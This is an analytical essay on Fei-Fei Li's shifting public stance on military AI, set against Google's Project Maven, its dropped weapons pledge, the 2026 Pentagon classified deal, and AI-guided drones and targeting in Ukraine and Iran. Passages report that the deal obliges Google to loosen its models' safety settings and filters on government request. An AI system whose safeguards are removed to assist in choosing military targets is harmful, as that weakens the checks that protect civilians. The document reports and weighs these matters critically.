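Someone who believed the project was harmless might also have wanted to explain why. Li could have suggested announcing that the software only labels objects and that people make every decision. She may have thought nobody would listen, and the reaction in 2018 suggests she would have been right, since many Google employees did not accept that explanation when the company offered it after the news broke.

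The most plausible account combines two of these explanations. Li wanted to protect Google's image, and she probably did not think that Maven crossed her own line. Moral unease is possible, but what she wrote supports it least. The published evidence also cannot rule out a less flattering explanation, that she had not thought much about where the line was until the protests forced her to, and then adopted a stricter position than the one she had acted on.

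Whether Li shifted in 2026 depends partly on which of these accounts is right. If she never regarded Maven as weaponized AI, her 2018 commitment was always compatible with some military work, and her remarks to Isaacson are close to what she already believed. If she came to regard it that way during the protests, she moved away from military AI in 2018 and may have moved back since. Either way, she was not opposed to all military use of AI in September 2017, when she was looking forward to a Pentagon contract and hoping to publicise it.

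## What Li said in public between 2018 and 2026

On 7 March 2018, the day after Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, *The New York Times* published an opinion article by Li about making AI that is good for people. She did not mention Maven, weapons or war. She may have finished the article before the news broke, but she had known about the contract for about six months.

Google reprinted the article on its blog as *How to make AI that's good for people*. In it Li set three goals for what she called "human-centered AI". Programs should capture more of the depth of human intelligence, they should help people rather than replace them, and their makers should consider the effect on humans at every step. Most of her examples were domestic or medical, such as sensors that check whether an elderly patient has taken the right dose of a drug. She came closest to discussing war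 when she listed "the geopolitical implications of a global intelligence race" among pitfalls that included bias and the loss of privacy, but she did not discuss the military side of such a race.

Her main claim was that technology has no values of its own. "Machine values are human values," she wrote, arguing that people remain responsible for what machines do, however autonomous they become. She had made a similar point in December 2017, when Ian Bremmer asked her about the values of profit-seeking technology companies. She replied that "our technology reflects our collective value", according to GZERO Media.

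This claim has two consequences for war. An army can't excuse a bad strike by blaming the software, because people remain responsible for it. AI also isn't naturally peaceful. If it takes on the values of whoever builds and uses it, and some of those people are soldiers, it will serve military purposes. Anyone who accepted Li's 2018 article had little reason to be surprised by her prediction to Isaacson.

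Li kept using the idea of "Humanistic AI" after she left Google and helped to found a Stanford institute named after it, so it was more than a slogan for selling cloud computing. But it was also part of the image she had wanted to protect in her emails, and promoting that image probably explains some of the article's timing and the company's willingness to reprint it.

A week after the article, Li gave a similar message in San Francisco, in a public discussion with Megan Smith, a former chief technology officer at the White House. VentureBeat (2018) quoted her as saying that a few big companies in Silicon Valley had a responsibility "to harness AI for the good of everyone" and should admit that they did not know everything. Both Google's managers and the employees who opposed Maven could have agreed with that.

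### The House hearing of June 2018

On 26 June, the month after the *Times* published her emails, Li testified before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. She was still a Google executive, but she appeared as chair and co-founder of AI4ALL, a charity that introduces high-school students from under-represented groups to AI research. The other witnesses were Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Timothy Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

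Li wrote in her memoir that she had feared the committee would see her as part of a scandal. Her mother, who was in hospital, told her to defend herself if it did. But no member asked her about Maven, and she remembered the hearing as the friendliest conversation about AI she had ever had.

In her written statement, *House Science Committee Testimony*, Li called AI "a powerful tool we’re only just beginning to understand". She wanted policymakers to discuss it as actively as they discuss nuclear technology, and she was glad that some companies had published ethical guidelines. She did not mention weapons or the armed forces in the statement or in her spoken remarks.

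Others at the hearing did discuss military uses of AI. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Gary Palmer asked all three witnesses how AI would be used in space, which he said China was militarising. Persons answered that weaponization was a key concern and that the Defense Department had to plan for adversaries with different ethics. Li did not join in. Later Bill Foster, a physicist, recommended a classified study of autonomous drones and complained that Congress was spending too much on "fighting the last war". He then asked Li whether a small number of heroes were behind most of the progress in AI.

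Li agreed with another member, Randy Weber, that losing dominance in AI would put the United States in "a really bad spot in worldwide competitiveness". This is weak evidence that she supported an arms race, because Weber's question was about competitiveness, he asked for a yes or no, and all three witnesses said yes.

When someone used the phrase "doomsday scenario", Li said that hers would be to wake up in 20 years and find that the people leading the technology still lacked diversity. Her choice was odd given that her warnings about weaponized AI had just been in the newspapers, but she was there to represent AI4ALL, which exists to prevent that lack of diversity.

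She also used an argument that she would repeat to Isaacson. Asked about jobs, Li replied that technology "inevitably throughout human civilization" changes the work people do. She added that researchers should study the change and that engineers should build tools to help workers such as nurses. Nobody at the hearing seems to have taken her prediction as approval of job losses. In 2026 she argued the same way about war, appealing to history, then making a forecast and expressing a wish for human control.

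At another point she said that people should not be "in harm's way" if machines could take their place. Her examples were firefighting, search and rescue, and disaster recovery, and did not include soldiers. Armies use the same argument to defend drones, because a pilot at a desk is safer than one in a cockpit.

### The memoir's account of Maven

Li published her memoir, *The Worlds I See*, in November 2023. She had left Google five years earlier and could choose what to cover in it, so what she wrote about Maven reveals more about her than what she didn't mention at a hearing.

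The first chapter, *Pins and Needles in D.C.* (Macmillan), is about the morning of her testimony. Li writes that her job at Google placed her in the middle of the "techlash", a wave of public anger at technology companies. She attributes the anger at AI to biased algorithms, fears of job losses and the prospect of mass surveillance. She does not mention the Pentagon contract, although it had put her own name in the news.

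Li gets to Project Maven much later, after describing how an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Amazon was tracking warehouse workers, and privacy campaigners had criticised Microsoft for selling facial recognition. She writes that she too was drawn into a controversy, over Maven, a contract between Google Cloud and the Defense Department. Tension inside the company spread to the press some months later and revived an old argument about technology's role in military affairs. She adds that the techlash had arrived and AI could not stay out of it. The next scene is about her mother's surgery.

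In these roughly four sentences, Li does not explain what the software did, say whether Google should have agreed to supply it, or mention her emails or her statement to the *Times*. Someone who knew nothing else about the affair would learn that she had been caught up in it, but not that she had been excited about the deal and had advised colleagues to hide that it involved AI.

Some reviewers of *The Worlds I See* misdescribed the Maven contract. The Publishers Weekly reviewer wrote, in the fuller text that LibraryAware carries, that it was for "AI-powered facial recognition technology". Li does not write this, and Google's own timeline for Maven covered detecting, classifying and tracking objects. The reviewer may have conflated the passage on Maven with the sentence just before it, which is about Microsoft's facial recognition. A reviewer at The Conversation called the affair the "one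 controversy" of Li's time at Google and described it as "a proposed partnership", though Google had signed the contract and started work.

An unsigned review, PrometheusRoot's *The Worlds I See*, repeats the mistake about facial recognition but makes a better criticism. The reviewer found the Google chapters "a bit guarded" and thought that a book in favour of human-centred AI should have argued harder about the one case that tested the idea. The reviewer also wrote that Li feared the Pentagon's tools could lead to digital authoritarianism. Li does express that fear several pages earlier, but about large companies releasing AI that is opaque, biased and easy to fool, and she doesn't connect it with Maven.

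The charge that Li is guarded is fair even without that error. She devotes far more space to her mother's illness than to the contract, which is reasonable in a memoir, and she may have owed Google some confidentiality. But she could still have said what she thought about military work in general. PrometheusRoot's reviewer also complained that the phrase "human-centered" "can absorb almost any position", because Li never says what it rules out. A supporter of Maven, for example, could call the software human-centred because it relieved exhausted analysts and left the decisions to them, while an opponent could say that no system for finding people to attack deserves the name.

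### Killer robots and the Manhattan Project

War appears elsewhere in the memoir, usually as something other people worry about. In a page of reading notes titled *The Worlds I See*, Chan copied out an account of a discussion in Li's Stanford laboratory about *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of very capable AI. The students talked about "killer robots", whether a program could be conscious and whether a person could fall in love with one. Li was struck by how hard it had become to dismiss such talk.

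Her fullest comment is in a scene at Google, where she spoke to engineers and product managers who reported to her. She told them she had loved physics for as long as she could remember, but that its beauty was bound up with things like the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. She said AI had its own dangers, including killer robots and widespread surveillance. She described these as frightening and worth worrying about, but also as extreme cases that were unlikely to arrive the next day. She wanted the team to adopt an ethical framework for the decisions in front of it. A newly hired researcher then asked what an ethical framework was, and Li realised she was not sure either.

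Li dates the meeting to the autumn of 2018, which is hard to fit with the rest of the book. She next describes a talk to Google's summer interns "a few months" later (as translated), while she still worked there, but her sabbatical ended in September 2018. The meeting may have taken place in the autumn of 2017, when Google was joining Maven. If so, she was telling her staff that military robots were a remote concern in the same season that her division began work on drone footage.

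In either case, she was already comparing AI with physics, a science she loved that had also produced a terrible weapon. The comparison makes it unlikely that she believed AI would stay out of war. She also distinguished killer robots, which she treated as an extreme case, from image-analysis software, which she treated as ordinary business.

Near the end of the book, Li, back at Stanford, tries to persuade a sceptical student that ethics matters to his research. She tells him how quickly facial recognition went from science fiction to a public issue, and lists the questions that journalists, politicians and activists began to ask, including whether it would lead to AI weapons. She calls them good questions but does not answer them.

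### Interviews about the memoir

Li was more direct about weapons in an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks* to promote the book. When the interviewer asked how urgently AI needed guardrails, Li said she was less interested in an "existential-terminator crisis" than in current social problems, some of which she considered catastrophic risks. She named disinformation, the effect on jobs, bias, privacy infringement and weaponization, and called them all "very urgent".

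Li had told her team at Google that killer robots were unlikely to arrive tomorrow, but by 2023 she treated the danger as much closer and listed weaponization among the things to deal with now. "Weaponization" is the broader term, since it can include targeting programs and cheap drones that steer themselves, not all of which are killer robots. Li gave no examples and did not say whether she meant armies, terrorists or both. She then said that the lack of public money for AI research was even more urgent.

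The same interviewer asked Li about the most creative uses of AI she had seen at Google Cloud. She described a Japanese farmer who sorted cucumbers with image recognition, and researchers who ran a facial recognition program on hundreds of hours of films to compare the screen time of male and female actors. She said that comparison was "just too daunting" for people to do by hand. The Pentagon had wanted Maven for much the same reason, but Li did not mention Maven. She may well have had it in mind when she said that she first saw "the messiness of this technology coming of age" in 2017 and 2018, and that technologists now had responsibilities in ethics and regulation for which nobody had trained them.

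In another interview that year, with the *Guardian*, Li called AI a tool and compared her responsibility for it to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's for electricity. Maxwell worked out the theory of electromagnetism and died in 1879, before cities had public power stations, so few people would hold him responsible for the electric chair. The comparison suits Li's work on ImageNet, which other researchers put to uses she did not choose, but it suits her time at Google less well, because there she helped run a company that sold AI to the military.

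Other journalists wrote about different dangers. In *Fei-Fei Li Started an AI Revolution by Seeing Like an Algorithm*, a profile for *Wired*, Levy (2023) pressed her about racial and sexual bias in image collections, and she replied that if her field had done things badly, it had to fix them. He did not write about Maven. The reviewer at The Conversation reported that in a discussion with Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, Li spoke of disinformation, lost privacy and the replacement of human work. Rice was well placed to discuss AI and war, and the subject may have come up even though the reviewer's short summary doesn't mention it.

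### The Ferriss interview

In 2025, when Li was running World Labs, she gave a long interview to the podcaster Tim Ferriss, who published it in full in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts*. She says nothing about military AI in the interview. The only weapons she mentions are the fighter jets she loved as a girl, including the F-117 and the F-16, whose speed and engineering helped draw her to physics.

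This silence is easy to explain. While asking why Li's family left China, Ferriss told her that they would not get into geopolitics, because plenty of other people wanted to fight over it. Li would have had to change the subject to talk about war. She did have one good chance to bring it up, when Ferriss asked which developments seemed nearly inevitable. She mentioned the demand for electricity, more AI and the arrival of robots, then moved on to trends she thought people underrated, such as AI in schools. The spread of AI in armies would have fitted either list.

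She also described uses of Marble, World Labs' program for generating three-dimensional scenes. Film-makers and game designers used it, a psychiatric researcher wanted to use it to study what triggers patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and engineers could train robots in its scenes. She did not mention that a company that trains robots in simulation could also sell to an army.

In this interview, Li already uses much of the vocabulary of her later answer to Isaacson. She calls herself a "pragmatic optimist", rejects both utopian and doomsday forecasts, and worries that people overlook the "messy middle" between them. She describes science and technology as among the most powerful tools for building civilisations, and says that people want to do good even though "we do a lot of bad things" along the way. When Isaacson brought up war, she could draw on ideas she had been applying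 to schools and jobs.

On 30 December 2025 the Chinese technology site TMTPost published an interview that quoted Li as saying, "I believe in humanity, not AI" (Zhao, 2025). She had made much the same point in 2018, when she wrote that the technology will be as good or as bad as the people behind it.

### How far her public words reveal her beliefs

Li's memoir gives a reason to treat what she said at Google with caution. She writes that speaking for the company meant answering to executives, publicists and even lawyers, and that she was frightened at the thought of departing from the script. She mostly gave journalists and analysts safe remarks about AI and business. Towards the end of her sabbatical, she put aside the publicity team's talking points and spoke freely to about 700 interns, using only the first two sentences of her prepared speech.

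Li was a Google executive when she wrote the 2018 article and made her statement to the *Times*, so both carry slightly less weight, though that does not make them insincere. She said that people are responsible for their tools when she was an executive, a professor and the head of a startup, and this consistency is the best evidence that she meant it. The evidence is weaker for her refusal to work on weaponizing AI, because she stated it under pressure and did not repeat it in her account of Maven.

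What Li said in public depended as much on the questions she was asked as on her job. Neither McKinsey's interviewer nor Ferriss asked her whether armies should use AI. Isaacson did ask about the military, and that may be most of the reason her answer seemed new. She could have held the same opinion for years without volunteering it, particularly after her experience in 2018.

Li was probably freest to speak between leaving Google in 2018 and founding World Labs in 2024. In those years she brought up weapons in her memoir and to McKinsey, both times as a danger. This does not show that she opposed every military use, since people who support armies also worry about weapons. But she did not argue for defence work in those years either.

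### What was new in the Isaacson interview

When Li called technology a double-edged sword, she was restating an earlier view in new words. In the 2018 article she had written that AI's impact could be "for better or worse", and she told Congress that it would improve life with proper guidance and widen inequality without it. Her prediction that armies will use AI also follows from what she had said for years, although she had not put it so plainly. Her sense of how near the problem was seems to have changed gradually. In her recollection of the Google meeting, the problem was remote. She described it to McKinsey as urgent and to Isaacson as part of ordinary history.

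Her remark that people sometimes need AI to defend peace has no clear precedent in the article, the testimony or the interviews with McKinsey and Ferriss. In those she talked about helping nurses, teachers, farmers and film-makers, but never soldiers. She may have held this view earlier, given how warmly she had written about the Maven contract in private. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine may also have influenced her, as Isaacson had mentioned the war just before she answered.

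Li did not tell Isaacson that she would refuse to work on weaponized AI, and she had not said so earlier to McKinsey or Ferriss either.

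## The military work of Google and AMD

Between Li's two statements, large technology companies mostly stopped avoiding military work. Google gave up Project Maven after its staff protested in 2018. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, although hundreds of employees objected. Li joined a chipmaker with defence customers the same year. Her remarks to Isaacson were close to the industry's normal position by late 2026, but they would have caused an uproar if a Google executive had made them in May 2018.

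### The protest of 2018

Many Google employees first heard of Maven in late February 2018, when word spread inside the company. By May, nearly 4,000 of them had signed an internal petition demanding that Google cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work, according to Gizmodo (2018).

About a dozen people resigned, the first known group to leave Google in protest at a business decision. Some objected to AI in drone warfare, and others were as angry about how managers had handled the matter. Google had told staff that it was drafting safeguards for the use of machine learning and that they would get an update within weeks, but by May they had seen nothing. One employee said the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract".

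Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended the project and held several sessions where speakers argued for and against it. On 1 June, she told her staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven". Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) puts the number of signatures at more than 4,000 and reports that she presented the decision as the natural end of an 18-month contract that would run out in March 2019.

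The protesters had won less than people often remember. Google did not cancel the Maven contract, so it could keep working on the project for nine more months, and Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI, the Pentagon's much larger cloud contract. Letting Maven lapse was also an easy concession, since it required no action from Google when the term ended.

### The weapons clause

On 7 June, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly ..." and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

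This clause might not have ruled out Maven. A company lawyer could have argued that the software's principal purpose was analysis and that it facilitated injury only indirectly. An opponent could have answered that "implementation" covers what a customer does with a product, and that the Pentagon was using this software in an armed campaign.

Google said openly that it would continue its military work in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and that it would look for more ways to help. This effectively refused the petition's second demand.

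The clause also resembled Li's statement from the week before. She had said she would not work on a project that she thought was meant to weaponize AI, and Google said it would not build a technology whose principal purpose was to injure people. Both tests suit a product made for one customer and one task, but they are much harder to apply to a product that does thousands of things, including helping an army.

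In February 2025 Google replaced the list with three broad tenets, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration, and dropped the pledge on weapons. Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that announced the new principles, did not mention weapons but gave general reasons for the update. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that was becoming as pervasive as mobile phones, and governments and international bodies had published their own standards. Google also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win. It wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

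Only the last reason has much to do with weapons. A company can sell a pervasive technology and still forbid some uses of it, as Google continued to do with illegal ones. The argument from competition explains why Google might want to work with the American military, but not why it needed to drop its rule entirely instead of making an exception for democratic governments.

Google still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of a given project substantially outweighed the risks. It also said it would consider whether the project required custom research or used technology that was already widely available. The old text let an employee ask whether a product fell into a named category, but an employee can now argue only that managers have weighed the benefits and risks wrongly.

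### The agreement of April 2026

The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google and other leading AI companies in 2025. It then pressed AI companies to make their tools available on classified networks without the usual restrictions. The military uses those networks for sensitive work such as mission planning and weapons targeting.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees released a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as staff of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reported that they wanted Google to refuse all classified AI work for the Pentagon.

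The signers wrote, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," and added that the systems make mistakes, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Their main argument was that Google would not be able to see what the military did with its models on a classified network, because such a network has no connection to the outside. Google would have to take the Pentagon's word that nobody was using the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

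Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, a person familiar with it said in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement. A Google spokesperson said it amended an existing contract and gave the Pentagon API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to Google's models.

Neither side appears to have published the contract. Most of what is known about its wording comes from the news site The Information, whose findings Reuters relayed in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). According to that report, the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". Other sources support this central term. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a source who confirmed "all lawful use". In May the Pentagon,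 now renamed the Department of War, announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that it had reached agreements with Google and seven other companies for "lawful operational use".

The parties also agreed that the system is not meant for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and "should not be used for" either unless people properly oversee and control it. A lawyer would normally write "shall not" to forbid something. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who thought this wording placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

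The same sentence also mentions target selection, but the limit applies only where human oversight is missing, so software that proposes targets for an officer to approve seems to be allowed. In March 2018, Google reassured the public that Maven would only recognise images and would use unclassified data. The 2026 agreement places Google's models on classified networks and does not rule out using them to help choose what to attack.

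The deal also gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read that requirement as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called the deal "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

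The "lawful" limit is also looser than it may sound. Legal experts told Nolan that American authorities can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyze it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Congress could tighten the law, but Axios reported that it was far from passing any limits on military AI.

Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It told Reuters that giving the government access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), the company said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of suppliers. This defence has some force because Google also sold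 the product to other customers, though few of them can ask for changes to the safety filters.

### Why the second protest failed

The 2026 letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. That was a quarter of the 2018 total, even though Google's parent company had roughly doubled its workforce in between. The signers asked for less than those in 2018, who had wanted Google to give up military work entirely. Google still did not grant their requests, and managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the military.

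Bad timing explains part of this. The contract that employees opposed in 2018 was due to expire, so Greene could give in without breaking an agreement. In 2026 Google signed the deal on the day the letter came out. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this", but most staff had no chance to join in, and some did not know about the deal even after Google had signed it. The anonymous researcher complained that managers had never clearly announced the negotiations.

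Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, thought that Google had learned from the first revolt. She told the reporter that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also weakened employees' position, and companies hoped that AI might replace some engineers. Managers who are already cutting jobs have less reason to fear resignations. Her account is plausible, though she no longer worked at Google when she gave it.

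Rival companies probably mattered more. Google had historically avoided most military work, so Maven made it look unusual, and it could return to its earlier position fairly easily. By the second protest, Pichai could point to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which had accepted similar terms, and to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk for refusing them. Google's rules no longer helped the protesters either, because the company had removed its weapons pledge 14 months earlier.

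The product had also changed, which makes individual refusal much harder. In 2018 an engineer could avoid Maven by staying off the team that built it. Gemini has no separate military team in that sense, and anyone who improves the model improves it for the Pentagon. "Suddenly, the things I’ve pushed to improve might be used in very different ways," the DeepMind researcher said. An engineer with this objection would have to stop working on Google's main AI product.

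Some of DeepMind's British staff sought recognition for their trade unions. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the Communication Workers Union, 98 per cent of its members at DeepMind who voted had backed the bid, and the workers wanted to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using Google's AI. The percentage covers union members only, so it is weak evidence of what DeepMind's staff as a whole think. On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Google said the unions had asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday. If so, even full recognition might not give them a say over military contracts.

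Li left Google almost eight years before this agreement and had no known part in it, but it provides context for her remarks. In 2018, journalists and thousands of her colleagues treated a contract to label drone footage as a scandal. By the time she told Isaacson that armies would use AI, eight large companies, including Google, had agreed to supply it for classified work.

### World Labs joins AMD

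AMD designs processors for personal computers, game consoles and data centres. It is a distant second to Nvidia in accelerator chips for training and running AI. On 28 September 2026 it agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in its own shares. The price was roughly $117 million for each of World Labs' 70 or so employees, but less than 1 per cent of AMD's market value of about $1 trillion.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, explained the purchase in an interview in The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026). Chip designers have to guess years ahead what AI programs will need, and Su expected that having researchers who create those programs in-house would help AMD build better systems. AMD also wanted more AI models of its own to offer data-centre customers. Li said that World Labs needed more and more computing power as it grew. In July,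 the startup had bought SceniX, a company that trains robots in realistic virtual worlds. The article quotes neither woman citing defence as a reason for the deal.

AMD completed the purchase on 16 November. Li became an executive vice president and chief scientist, reporting directly to Su. Her researchers are to continue their work on foundational models and collaborate with AMD's engineers, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026).

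The two companies were already close. AMD's investment arm had invested in World Labs' Series B, an early funding round, and again in a later round that it announced in March 2026, according to AMD's *Investing in World Labs* (2026). Su and Li appeared on stage together at the CES technology show in January. The companies' engineers had worked together since 2025 to make World Labs' models run well on AMD's chips, and Li called Su a great friend, Oreskovic reported.

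### What AMD sells to the military

In the company description attached to its press releases, AMD lists its markets as cloud and AI infrastructure, embedded systems, AI PCs and gaming. It does not mention defence, but it has a defence business, much of it in embedded systems. These are chips that manufacturers build into other machines, such as cars, medical scanners and radars.

AMD acquired most of this business in 2022, when it bought Xilinx, the leading maker of field-programmable gate arrays. Customers can change the circuits in these chips after they leave the factory by loading a new design. The chips suit military equipment well. A radar manufacturer may need only a few thousand, too few to justify the cost of a custom chip, and it can update the circuits if an enemy finds a new way to jam the signal.

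AMD makes some of these chips specifically for military and aerospace customers. Its defence-grade versions have tougher packaging and work between about −55 and 125 degrees Celsius, and other versions tolerate the radiation in space. The circuits are often much the same as in the commercial versions, but consumer products such as game consoles don't need the tougher packaging. AMD therefore knows roughly what these products are for, even if it doesn't know which aircraft or missile a particular chip will end up in.

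AMD's annual reports list aerospace and defence as a market for its embedded chips but do not give separate sales figures. The embedded division brought in $3.6 billion of the company's $25.8 billion revenue in 2024, or 14 per cent. Because the division also serves carmakers, factories and telephone networks, its defence sales must make up less than 14 per cent of AMD's revenue. This excludes any processors that armed forces buy inside ordinary computers.

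AMD's best-known government machine is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that became the fastest in the world in November 2024. It runs on tens of thousands of AMD's MI300A chips, which combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. Livermore shares the machine with the two other American nuclear weapons laboratories. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992, so scientists simulate how warheads age and whether they would still work.

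The machine has a military purpose, which AMD knew when it took the order, although the MI300A is a general-purpose chip that a university could use to model the climate. It is less clear whether the machine counts as weaponized AI, because much of a warhead simulation is conventional physics that needs no AI.

AMD's chips can also reach armed forces without an agreement between the company and a government. The War Department named eight suppliers of AI for classified networks, including Nvidia but not AMD. The list also includes Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, which all rent servers with AMD processors to commercial customers. These three companies may use the same processors in their classified data centres, but public information does not show whether they do.

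Li's 2018 commitment would exclude some of this work more clearly than the rest. Directing research into a chip meant to help a missile recognise its target would, on almost any reading, be working on a project to weaponize AI, but helping to design a faster accelerator for data centres would not, even if the Pentagon later bought thousands. Nothing published by early December connects her with AMD's defence products. However, a chief scientist advises on all of a company's research, so it is harder for her to avoid one part of the business than it would be for an engineer on a single team.

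### Whether the new job explains her words

Gioino wrote that Li's comments "arrive as she takes on a major corporate role". A reader could easily conclude that the job caused the comments, though Gioino did not claim this, and the conclusion is worth checking.

Li had a financial interest. AMD paid for World Labs in shares, so as a co-founder she presumably now owns some, and she works for a company with military customers. Anthropic's experience also gives any supplier's executives a reason not to sound hostile to the Pentagon. But defence is a small part of AMD's business, and a thoughtful answer on a podcast was unlikely to affect its sales.

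The timing gives the suggestion little support. *Fortune* published the remarks 13 days after the purchase closed because Isaacson's producers had scheduled the episode for 1 December. The suggestion is also hard to test by dates alone. The recording date is unknown, and even a date in the spring would not rule out AMD's influence, since AMD was already an investor and technical partner.

Her refusal to take a side fits both a commercial motive and an honest belief that the subject is complicated. An executive who wanted defence contracts could have agreed with Palmer Luckey, so her answer does not look much like a sales pitch. But a cautious executive might have stayed neutral to avoid upsetting anyone.

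Sceptics have a better argument from her time at Google. In 2017 she was excited about a military contract that her division was trying to win. In May 2018, while Google was being criticized for that contract, she said that working on a project to weaponize AI was against her principles, and the company issued a similar pledge about a week later. In 2026 she gave a moderate answer that would suit AMD. Each time, her words suited the business she worked in. The pattern is suggestive, but it covers three occasions over nine years, and people also tend to join companies whose work they already approve of.

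The changes at Google suggest another explanation. Pichai ran the company both when it adopted the weapons pledge and when it dropped it, so his view of military AI changed without a change of employer. In between, Russia invaded Ukraine, and competition with China became a common argument in the industry. Li could have become more willing to accept military AI for the same reasons, and her move to AMD might have had nothing to do with it.

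The commercial explanation would be much stronger if Li had told an interviewer in 2024 that AI should play no part in defence, then said the opposite after AMD invested. An email in which AMD's publicity staff advised her on how to answer questions about war would also make it much stronger. A recording from her years at Stanford in which she said that countries sometimes need AI to defend themselves would count in her favour, because it would show that she held the view before she had any tie to AMD. A statement that cost the company money, such as one opposing the sale of its chips for autonomous weapons, would also count in her favour.

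## Whether war always uses the latest tools

Li supported her prediction with a list of tools that people had taken to war, from stones to aircraft. Her prediction has already come true in Ukraine and in the war with Iran. But the list doesn't prove that armies always keep new tools, because it leaves out weapons they gave up, such as poison gas, germs and lasers built to blind people.

### Drones that steer themselves in Ukraine

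The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine usually flies it by watching video from its camera. The radio link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or comes within range of a jammer. Some manufacturers therefore add a small computer that can finish the flight. The pilot marks an object on the screen, such as a truck, and the software tracks it and steers the drone towards it, even if the link then fails.

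The pilot chooses the target and the moment of attack, and the software tracks the target and steers the drone for the last seconds. Google listed the same kind of tracking among Maven's first tasks in 2017, but here it guides an armed drone. If civilians walk up to the truck after the link is lost, the pilot may be unable to call off the drone.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. An army that had needed five to ten drones for each hit would then need fewer than two. Bondar relied heavily on Ukrainian developers and officials, who had reasons to praise the technology, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The drones do exist, since companies sell the guidance kits openly. In July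 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon order for 33,000 kits for Ukraine.

The drone war involves less AI than it may seem. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and credited them with most of the year's casualties in Ukraine (quoted in Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*), but human pilots steer most of those drones all the way to the target. Deen blurs the difference between piloted and autonomous drones when he writes of a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Lebanon and elsewhere.

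*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives a more careful estimate. Activists told the agency that armies had used drones that can strike independently, but only in a few cases. Because these activists want a treaty, they have good reason to stress the danger, which makes their modest estimate more believable.

### Software that proposed targets in Iran

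American forces used a decision-support system in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. According to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Washington Post* reporting, they used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day. The *Post* had reported in March that Claude was running inside the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and which grew out of Project Maven.

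The system puts satellite pictures, drone video and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and a language model can search and summarise reports and help rank the targets. An officer then decides whether to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, acknowledged in March that they were using AI and said that humans would always make the final decision.

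The evidence that the military used AI in Iran is good, because the commander confirmed it. The figure of 1,000 targets is harder to interpret. "Identify" could mean that the software found missile launchers no analyst had noticed, or that it looked up coordinates for sites American planners had been watching for years, which is much closer to clerical work. The military has not published how many of the software's suggestions officers rejected, which would be the best evidence of how much they were deciding for themselves.

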